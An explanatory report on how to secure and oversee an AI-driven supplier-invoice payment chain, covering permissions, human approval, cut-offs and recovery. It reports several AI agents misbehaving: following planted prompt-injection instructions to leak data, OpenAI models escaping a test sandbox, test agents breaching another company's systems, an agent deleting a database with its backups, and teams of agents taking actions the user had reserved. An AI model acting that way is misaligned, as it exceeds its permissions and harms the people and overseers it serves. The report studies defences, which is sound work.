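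Limits on running totals are harder to enforce than they look, as Peng (2026) explains in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. Suppose the company has already paid a supplier €90,000 today, and two bots each submit another €10,000 at the same moment. Each bot checks the total before the other's payment is counted and finds that its own payment fits, so both go through and the total reaches €110,000, which is over the limit. Peng calls this stale authorisation. It can also happen when a person approves a payment and other payments use up the limit before it goes out.

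Processing payments one at a time would solve the problem but make unrelated payments wait. Peng's system, MasuGate, protects only the records that a rule depends on. When approval is delayed, it either reserves the amount in the meantime or repeats the check afterwards. MasuGate broke no rules in a scripted purchasing test, while two existing tools, as configured for the test, allowed actions based on outdated budgets and stock levels.

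A list of approved payees limits where money can go, but its effectiveness depends on how the software checks the payee. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared three ways of validating the values in an agent's tool calls. Of the attack variants that otherwise worked, a naive version blocked 45%, a hardened version 82%, and a version based on capabilities, the kind of reference Hardy recommended, 97%.

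### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person or program can complete it alone. In the invoice chain, no stage should be able both to change a supplier's bank account and to pay that supplier. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled a stage with both permissions could put a new account on the approved list and then send money to it without breaking any rule.

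If the same reasoning model writes the orders for both bots, a forged letter could still lead it to order the account change, even though the bots have separate jobs. The decision to change the account has to come from outside the model, for example from the employee who confirms the change with the supplier. For the same reason, no stage should be able to raise its own cap.

A permission table for the invoice chain might look like this:

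| Identity | May read | May do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Case status and logs | Start stages, pass on orders, request credentials for the bot | Cannot write or edit an order |
| Retrieval agent | Contracts and delivery records for the supplier on the invoice | Search | Contracts in force on the relevant date only |
| Reasoning model | The invoice and the retrieved passages | Return an order in a fixed format | No credentials and no network access |
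| Payment bot | The order, the supplier's record and the ledger | Pay one invoice | Approved payees only, €15,000 per payment, €100,000 per supplier per day |
| Supplier-records clerk | Supplier records and change requests | Change bank details after confirming them | Cannot order or make payments |
| Finance manager | Limits and logs | Change the limits | Cannot make payments or change bank details |

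The orchestrator needs particular protection because it can request payment credentials, which is a good reason to build it as ordinary software with no model inside.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Developers can also train a model to use fewer permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that such training raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 34 percentage points over an untrained model with the same instructions. Training only makes violations less likely, so ruling them out requires a separate program to test each action before it takes effect.

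Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a program in *Progent*. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the values in the call. The program applies the rules that forbid before those that allow, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule for the invoice chain could allow "pay invoice" only if the supplier is approved and the amount is at most €15,000.

Writing a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically unless it allows something the old one didn't, in which case it needs approval.

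For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, so the agent needs permission to read them and post the summary. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the drafting model follows that instruction and adds permission to send email, the solver will classify the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

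With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the policy changes needed approval.

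*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile text could still lead to a looser policy. The approval step addresses the second problem only if the approver reads the request.

Yu, Kim and Choi (*NOMOS*, 2026) got weaker results when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model. They compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS, which takes its rules from a written company policy instead of from each request.

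| Banking tasks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The test included only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference in how many the two systems completed could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also could not test Progent with hand-written policies, because its public code does not include any.

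Twelve of the 16 remaining attacks on Progent occurred in two tasks where the agent had to pay a bill but the request did not specify the account. A policy drafted from such a request cannot restrict the account. An invoice chain has this problem with every payment, because the invoice is its only request. NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. That rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill from a new payee. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still made a payment the attacker had asked for, because it went to a known payee.

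Rules written by a model need testing before use. In one NOMOS draft, the instruction to authenticate customers before any action became a rule that also blocked the two lookups needed to authenticate them. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. Reddy and colleagues point out that a rule also has to depend on something software can look up. For example, software can enforce "pay only approved suppliers" but not "pay only reasonable invoices".

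Permission limits may help less with newer models. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), restricting an agent to a plan based on the user's objective cut successful attacks by about 93%, but at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan left out. Without a defence, attacks on the older agent in the main test succeeded 45.7% of the time, while a newer agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs. For current models, limits are probably most useful for containing rare failures.

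The software that enforces these limits can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment in July. A reasoning model that can only return a three-field order has far fewer ways to look for such a flaw than an agent that can run commands.

### Restrictions that get lost between agents

Restrictions can also disappear at a handoff without any attack. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user withheld permission for some actions. In one task, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue no payments until the user approved the batch.

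Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average, while teams with supervisors did so in 11.7%. The teams' rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task for the other agents.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first kept a policy outside the team of agents and compared every action with the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models tested and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the second, the policy passed from agent to agent, and each could tighten but not loosen it. This stopped all unauthorised actions, but completion fell by up to 36.3 points because the agents tightened the policy so much that it blocked necessary work.

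A company should therefore store the permission table in one place and not rely on the stages to pass its rules along. The invoice chain also has an advantage over these teams because its first two stages have no payment tool to misuse, while the teams' preparation agents could reach the reserved tools.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for whether a combination of permissions is too dangerous. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

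- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent can read untrusted documents, access private data and send data outside the system, an attacker could use a hostile document to make the agent send them private data. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair of these capabilities.

| Agent | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive access | Changes or external communication |
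|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Yes, from the web | Yes, the user's details | Only with the user's confirmation or to trusted addresses |
| Web research assistant | Yes, from the web | No, it runs in an isolated browser | Yes, it fills in forms |
| Internal coding agent | No, only material from vetted authors | Yes, production systems | Yes, it changes them |

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could read the web first, then lose its external connection before it gets access to internal systems. An agent that needs all three properties at once requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

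The invoice chain as a whole has all three, because it reads suppliers' text, opens private contracts and makes payments. Splitting it into stages does not clearly solve this, since the supplier's text can still influence the order that reaches the bot. The chain might satisfy the rule without a person if software took the account from the supplier's record and recalculated the amount from the contract register and delivery record, so that the invoice determined neither.

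Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but neither account mentions any untrustworthy input. The agent therefore seems to have had a combination that the rule permits, so the rule would not have prevented the deletion.

### A wrong payment within every limit

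The €12,000 payment is below the €15,000 cap and goes to an approved supplier's correct account. The bot has permission to make it and uses a valid credential. The other limits in the table also work as intended and allow the payment, except the limit on contract dates, which blocks it only if someone has recorded that the old contract ended.

Lowering the cap to €11,000 would stop this payment, but also every correct payment above that amount. It would still allow a bill for 900 units at the old price, which comes to €10,800.

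*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also found that harmful actions remained possible when the policy allowed them. In its tests, fixed rules limited the harm even when an attacker controlled the model, and agents still completed 93–100% of ordinary tasks. The system referred 0.3 to 0.6 decisions per task to a person. At that rate, 10,000 invoices would produce 3,000 to 6,000 requests for approval.

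Permissions limit the loss from a wrong decision but do not correct the decision. The size of the loss depends on the cap and on how long the error goes unnoticed. At the old price, the daily limit still allows €16,000 of overpayments to one supplier. If the company reviews its payments every 20 working days, it could overpay that supplier by €320,000 between reviews, provided enough invoices arrive.

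## Human approval: where to put it and how well it works

The €12,000 payment is within the permission limits, but the buyer who negotiated the price cut would probably recognise the mistake. Whether a person stops the payment depends on what they see and how many other orders they have to approve.

### Four places for a person

| Arrangement | When the person acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
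| Approval of every order | Before each payment | Takes the most time, and attention drops |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Before payments that meet set conditions | Misses errors in orders that look ordinary |
| Sampling after the fact | After payment | Cannot prevent the payment |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | While the chain runs | The supervisor has to notice the problem in time |

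The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar range, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit the results later.

Most current agents run a task from start to finish and let the user inspect only the final result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). The user can still correct a draft report at that point, but in the payment chain the payment has already been made. If an agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the request "notification rather than control". Approval therefore belongs after the last automatic check and before the bot acts.

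Sampling can expose an error that repeats, but it can't prevent a payment. If an old contract affects 50 of the month's 10,000 invoices, a random 5% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of those 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A 1% sample has only about a 40% chance. The person checking the sample still has to look up which contract was in force.

A supervisor has little time to interrupt a bot that finishes a job in 16 seconds. The company can give the supervisor more time by collecting the day's orders and releasing them together in the afternoon. The supervisor might then notice that 50 of them go to the same supplier and hold those back. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and staged execution for similar reasons.

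### The workload

Having a person review all 10,000 orders a month, at two minutes each, takes 333 hours, more than two full-time jobs. With a threshold that sends only 5% of orders to a person, this falls to 500 orders and about 17 hours.

Which errors the threshold misses depends on how it selects those 500. In the earlier example, 266 of 10,000 orders are still wrong after the retrieval check. The check before payment then holds 133 of them, along with 195 correct ones.

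| Orders sent to a person | Hours a month | Wrong orders the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 333 | 266 |
| The 500 largest | 17 | 13 |
| The 328 that the check holds, plus 172 others | 17 | 135 |

The second row is based on the assumption that errors are as common in small orders as in large ones, and the third on the assumption that the 172 extra orders are a random selection. Selecting by the check's results is about ten times as effective as selecting by amount, but 131 wrong orders still go out without human review. At €2,000 each, they cost €262,000.

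### What the approver must see

Suppose the old contract ended on 30 June and the supplier delivered the parts on 14 July. Each extra fact changes how the approver sees the order.

| Information | What the approver can tell |
|---|---|
| Payee, account and €12,000 | The order looks normal |
| The invoice, for 1,000 units at €12 | The order matches the invoice |
| Contract version 1, valid until 30 June, and the delivery date | The contract had ended before delivery |
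| Contract version 2, with a price of €10 | The order is €2,000 too high |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

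The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four displays. Every participant made 12 decisions, six of them on requests they should have refused.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
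| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last display contained the same facts as the log and combined them into a plain statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows. That seems to have helped, though the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the requests they should have refused. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

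For the invoice, the equivalent statement would be: "This order uses a €12 price from a contract that ended before delivery. The current price is €10." Software should build that statement from the contract register, because the reasoning model's account may repeat the model's mistake. If the register has no end date for the contract, the display should show that the date is missing.

Software with access to the current price could block the order automatically. The display matters more when the facts need judgement, for example when the register lists two active prices or the supplier delivered half the parts before the price changed.

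The agent's own reasoning is a poor substitute for these facts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped it because it was too long or took too much attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how people check an agent's record of its steps. One participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

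In those studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Approvers also need a way to change an action, as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person confirm an action or take over and change its details. An approver who knows the new price could then correct the order to €10,000 instead of rejecting it and waiting for the model to try again. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions, whether the person approves or rejects.

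### How well people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with an automatic check. In the test, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

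The testers were probably less careful because they had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automatic check. But the drop during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. In the invoice example, about 97% of the orders that reach the final check are correct, so a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. But 41% of the orders that the check holds are wrong, so a 97% approval rate for those would be alarming. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more telling. A plan is a single decision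 about the whole task, and people evidently give it more thought.

Approval also changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers on public software projects. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

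The agents' code may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation because the reviewers who began approving more code also commented less, but people also comment less on good code.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the figure passes 40% after about 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

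*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

Attentive people miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them. An approver makes the same mistake by checking only that 1,000 × €12 is €12,000, which would not reveal a wrong quantity or price.

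Professional reviewers may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid crowd workers or unfamiliar tasks. An accounts clerk checking supplier invoices is closer to those experts than to Anthropic's testers.

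### Why reviewing more can catch less

The workload figures don't account for how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose each reviewer catches 17% of wrong orders among the first 50 in a day and 5% after that, which are roughly the rates Anthropic's testers achieved. Full review means 500 orders a day over 20 working days. Two reviewers with 250 each would catch an average of 7.4% of the errors, or about 20 of the 266. One reviewer with only the 25 orders a day selected mainly by the check would catch 17% of the 135 errors among them, or about 23.

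Selective review therefore catches slightly more errors in a twentieth of the time. A well-informed clerk should have much higher detection rates, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between the rates for the short and long lists. Selective review catches at least as many errors if people are at least twice as likely to spot an error on the short list as on the long one. If checking 250 orders a day didn't tire people, full review would catch about twice as many errors as selective review.

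Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then became steadily worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous actions got through.

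Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. A company cannot use it to decide what share to review. A best rate of 64% makes sense when two thirds of the actions are dangerous, but not when fewer than 3% of the orders are wrong.

Companies can measure how well their own reviewers perform. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since very fast approvals may mean nobody is reading the requests. A better test, following Anthropic's design, would add a few deliberately wrong orders that the bot cannot pay and count how many the reviewers stop. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

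### A rule for choosing which orders to review

| Factor | Ask for approval before payment if |
|---|---|
| Results of the checks | A check failed, could not run or found conflicting records |
| Reversibility | The company probably could not get the money back |
| Size of loss | The most it could lose is above a set amount |
| Novelty | The payee, account, contract or price is new, or the quantity is unusual |

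A simple rule is to ask for approval if a check did not pass, if something about the order is new, or if a large loss would be hard to reverse. The bot pays everything else automatically, and a person reviews a random sample afterwards.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payee as well as the amount. The company can deduct a €2,000 overpayment from a regular supplier's next invoice, but it may never recover €2,000 sent to a fraudster. A payment to a new account should therefore require human approval even when it is small. The loss can also be much smaller than the payment, since the mistake in the €12,000 order costs only €2,000.

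IMDA's list of possible checkpoints is similar. It includes high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and users can add their own conditions. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. Applied strictly, that would require a person to approve every order, but elsewhere IMDA describes a setup where only payments above a set amount need approval.

Under this rule, the €12,000 order probably goes to a person only if someone has registered the new contract. If nobody has, the novelty condition would instead stop the first order at the correct price of €10. That false alarm could still be useful, because the reviewer would learn about the price cut and could look for earlier payments at €12.

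Before adopting the rule, the company can apply it to past orders and count how many each condition would have sent for review. If the total is more than the reviewers can handle, the company should narrow the condition that finds the fewest real errors per review.

### The dispute over routine approval

Some people want a human to approve every consequential action. Bolling (2026) argues in *When the machine should stop and call a human* that companies must decide when a person needs to be involved in a workflow, "not just notified". Bolling, who runs an investor-relations technology company, cites a July incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems. The breach ran for three days before OpenAI's security team realised its agents were responsible.

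Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give a more general reason in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Developers build agents to handle situations nobody listed in advance, so no test before deployment can cover everything an agent might do. Someone therefore has to judge its actions while it runs.

The opposing view is that routine approval gives false comfort. Markus Nispel, a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become a ritual that makes it hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake. He wants people to review outcomes and confirm that the system stayed within its limits. He also proposes that agents start by making suggestions and gain more freedom as they prove reliable.

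Supporters of approval can reply that a review the next morning is too late for a payment the company cannot recover. Limits also let through any wrong order that fits within them. Nispel's own example shows how a later review can fail. An agent in a badly built system fixes a network fault overnight but makes three other changes broader than intended. The person who reads the logs in the morning assumes all is well.

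Critics of approval can answer that a person who has stopped reading would not have prevented those changes either. Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this. They cite a 1983 observation, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for stepping in. A clerk who approves orders for two years without looking up a contract may no longer be good at it. They propose deliberate pauses in the process, training, rotation and continued practice, but only as suggestions in a position paper.

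*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the pauses. In its study of 303 people using compromised agents, effective warnings interrupted the work and were easy to verify. But a pause on every order would soon become routine.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The remaining dispute is over routine actions, where the evidence favours limits and automatic checks. Software can compare an order with the contract register 10,000 times without the lapses in attention a person would have. Human review is most useful when there is no reliable record to compare with, or when the records conflict.

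### What the EU and Singapore expect

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Some of these measures are built into the system, and the organisation that uses it puts others in place. The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

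The duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Paying supplier invoices is not among those examples, so Article 14 probably does not cover the chain described here, though it probably would cover a similar chain that screened job applicants.

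None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

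Singapore's framework is guidance, so it has no date of application. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May 2026 for any organisation that plans to deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. It covers ordinary business uses such as payments and gives more specific advice than Article 14. Under the framework, organisations should decide which actions need approval, keep the requests short and clear, train the approvers and audit their decisions. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default, so an invoice that needs approval would stay unpaid.

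## Stopping, undoing and tracing a failure

If the €12,000 order passes every check and the bot pays it, the company can still stop the bot from repeating the mistake, recover the money, and find out where the error began.

### Automatic cut-offs

A cut-off, or circuit breaker, halts a stage when its error rate or volume of work passes a threshold. Unlike a payment cap, which always applies, it responds to signs that something has gone wrong. AWS recommends tracking each stage's error rate and setting alarms that trigger a cut-off. The AWS cut-off then switches to a fallback, such as the simpler search mentioned earlier, but a payment chain should stop instead.

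An error-rate cut-off can count only the errors that someone detects. The bot reports a payment at an old price as successful, so the error has to be found later, for example by comparing payments with the buyers' purchase orders.

Suppose a new contract has just replaced an old one, and half the invoices in the queue are for the part it covers. The bot pays one invoice every 16 seconds, or 3.75 a minute, and uses the old price for that part. The cut-off fires at the sixth detected error in the last 100 payments. The expected number of wrong payments before the bot stops is roughly

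*k* ÷ *d* + *w* × *r* × *t*,

where *k* is the number of detected errors needed, *d* the share of errors that the comparison detects, *w* the share of payments that are wrong, *r* the number of payments per minute, and *t* the delay in minutes before a result arrives.

| Errors detected | Delay | Wrong payments before the stop | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 6 | €12,000 |
| Half | None | 12 | €24,000 |
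| Half | 10 minutes | 31 | €62,000 |
| Half | 1 hour | 125 | €249,000 |

The delay matters far more than the threshold. In the last row, firing at the third detected error would prevent six wrong payments, while cutting the delay to ten minutes would prevent about 94.

A low threshold also causes false stops. In the earlier example, about 133 of 10,000 payments are wrong with both handoff checks in place. If the comparison detects half of them, a threshold of two detected errors would stop the bot in about 14% of ordinary groups of 100 payments. Reid and colleagues, who recommend hard limits on how fast each agent can act and how much it can consume, concede that setting the thresholds is "non-trivial".

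If the purchase orders also show €12, the comparison finds no mismatch and the cut-off doesn't trigger. A limit on the number of payments wouldn't help either, because that number is normal. Such limits are better suited to faults like a retry loop that submits the same payment repeatedly.

### Small batches

Releasing payments in batches limits the damage even when detection is slow. If the bot pays 20 invoices and waits for the comparison before starting the next 20, it makes about ten wrong payments in this example, whether the results take ten minutes or an hour. The comparison would reveal about five of the ten, more than enough to justify holding the next batch.

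But with an hour's wait after each batch, 500 orders would take more than a day. Small batches therefore make the most sense after a change, such as a new reasoning model or a restart. The company can enlarge them as results show no errors.

Delaying the payment itself also gains time. Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period for deals between different organisations' agents, so that people can intervene before a deal becomes final. A company can do something similar by scheduling its bank transfers for the next day.

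### Pausing without losing track

Killing a bot halfway through a payment can leave it unclear whether the money went out. In a controlled pause, the orchestrator stops assigning jobs, lets the current ones finish, and marks every order as not started, completed or unresolved. Someone then has to look up the unresolved orders before the bot can retry them.

The shutdown also has to reach every stage. If the company shuts down only the reasoning model, the bot will keep paying the orders already in its queue. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems where one agent starts others, which may keep running after the first stops. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

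Restarting the queue can repeat the mistake. The waiting orders are still for €12,000 because the model wrote them before anyone corrected the contract record. The company should cancel them and send the invoices through the chain again.

The Australian report also says that the people who supervise the chain while it runs need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back staged actions and switch to manual work. It recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down or pause its less important agents, or the company should add reviewers. Reviewers should also have tools for searching and summarising the logs, and the company should test them with planted failures.

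### One key for each invoice

An action is idempotent if repeating the request has no further effect. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending €12,000 is not. The bot can make the payment idempotent by attaching an idempotency key, a unique label, to the request. The accounting system then carries out at most one request with that label.

If the payment request in the earlier timeout example includes a key, the accounting system stores the key with the first payment. When the bot submits the request again a minute later, the system finds the key and returns the original confirmation, so the manufacturer pays €12,000 once instead of twice.

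This also works when the first request is merely slow, which is when searching the ledger fails. The system acts on whichever copy arrives first and ignores the other.

In Li's experiments, offering agents a key for every action that changed something cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs. All the remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs performed every action exactly once. When some requests took a very long time to complete, waiting before a retry was less effective, even if the wait was an hour.

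*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time period. For invoices, a retry could get a new key if it falls in the next period or the model recalculates the amount. A better key would combine the supplier's number, the invoice number and the word "pay". Each part payment would also need its own number.

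The accounting system should also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount, as the billing service in Li's tests does. Otherwise, it might respond to a corrected order for €10,000 with the confirmation for €12,000.

Keys must also last long enough. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default, so a payment that times out on Friday could go out again if it is retried on Monday. An accounting system can prevent this by permanently rejecting repeated invoice numbers from the same supplier. This check also works for a bot that operates through the screen, because it doesn't need a special field for the key.

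### Preventing a duplicate is not the same as recovering

An idempotency key prevents the second payment but does not give the orchestrator the outcome of the first. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the difference by replaying 96 recorded model responses while introducing faults such as crashes and lost replies. The full system reserved an entry in a ledger before each action, marked the action as in progress, and closed the entry once it had evidence of the result. After a crash, it compared the ledger with the target system, a step called reconciliation.

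In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. With reconciliation turned off, the system still duplicated no actions, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the invoice chain, a paid invoice would still be listed as unresolved.

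The full system did not close an action without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 trials with faults in saving that evidence ended unresolved. It also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, which may matter little to a bot that already spends 16 seconds on each job. However, Xu used a small test database, not a real accounting system.

Tests of recovery have to count unresolved cases as well as duplicates. As *RetryBench* points out, a score based only on duplicates rewards a model that never retries, even when a retry is safe.

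### What the company can undo

An action is reversible if another action restores the earlier state. It is compensable if a later action can make up for its business effect, and irreversible if neither is possible.

| Action | Class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Save a payment as a draft | Reversible | Delete the draft |
| Schedule a payment for tomorrow | Reversible until the bank sends it | Cancel the payment |
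| Overpay a regular supplier by €2,000 | Compensable | Deduct €2,000 from the next invoice |
| Pay a fraudster who then withdraws the money | Irreversible | None the company can rely on |
| Send a confidential contract to the wrong supplier | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete it |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in a similar way before the system runs. It adds a class for actions that can be only partly compensated, and requires explicit authorisation for those that cannot be compensated at all.

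*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared format in which tools declare how reversible their actions are, with explicit rules for disclosing information. It notes that a widely used standard for connecting models to tools already lets a tool label itself as destructive or read-only. That standard warns against relying on labels from untrusted sources, so a company should keep its own list of labels for payment tools.

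Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the system around it. Deleting a database is reversible if a separate backup exists, but the PocketOS deletion also removed the volume-level backups.

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly restore what the agent has changed outside. This is risky because a reasoning model rewound to before a payment has no record of having ordered it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and workspace together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. According to Li, it treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from a log, so rewinding does not repeat the calls.

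### Sagas

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing. This works poorly for long business processes, because other work has to wait or a single failure undoes many changes. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits the long transaction into small ones and gives each a compensating action.

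| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Record the invoice in the ledger | Post a reversing entry |
| Reserve the money in the budget | Release the reservation |
| Pay the supplier | Claim a refund |
| Email the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction |

If the payment fails, the orchestrator releases the budget reservation and then reverses the ledger entry, working backwards from the last completed step.

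A saga would not undo the €12,000 payment by itself, because every step succeeded. Someone has to discover the error first. The best remedy is then to claim back €2,000 rather than recover the full €12,000 and pay again.

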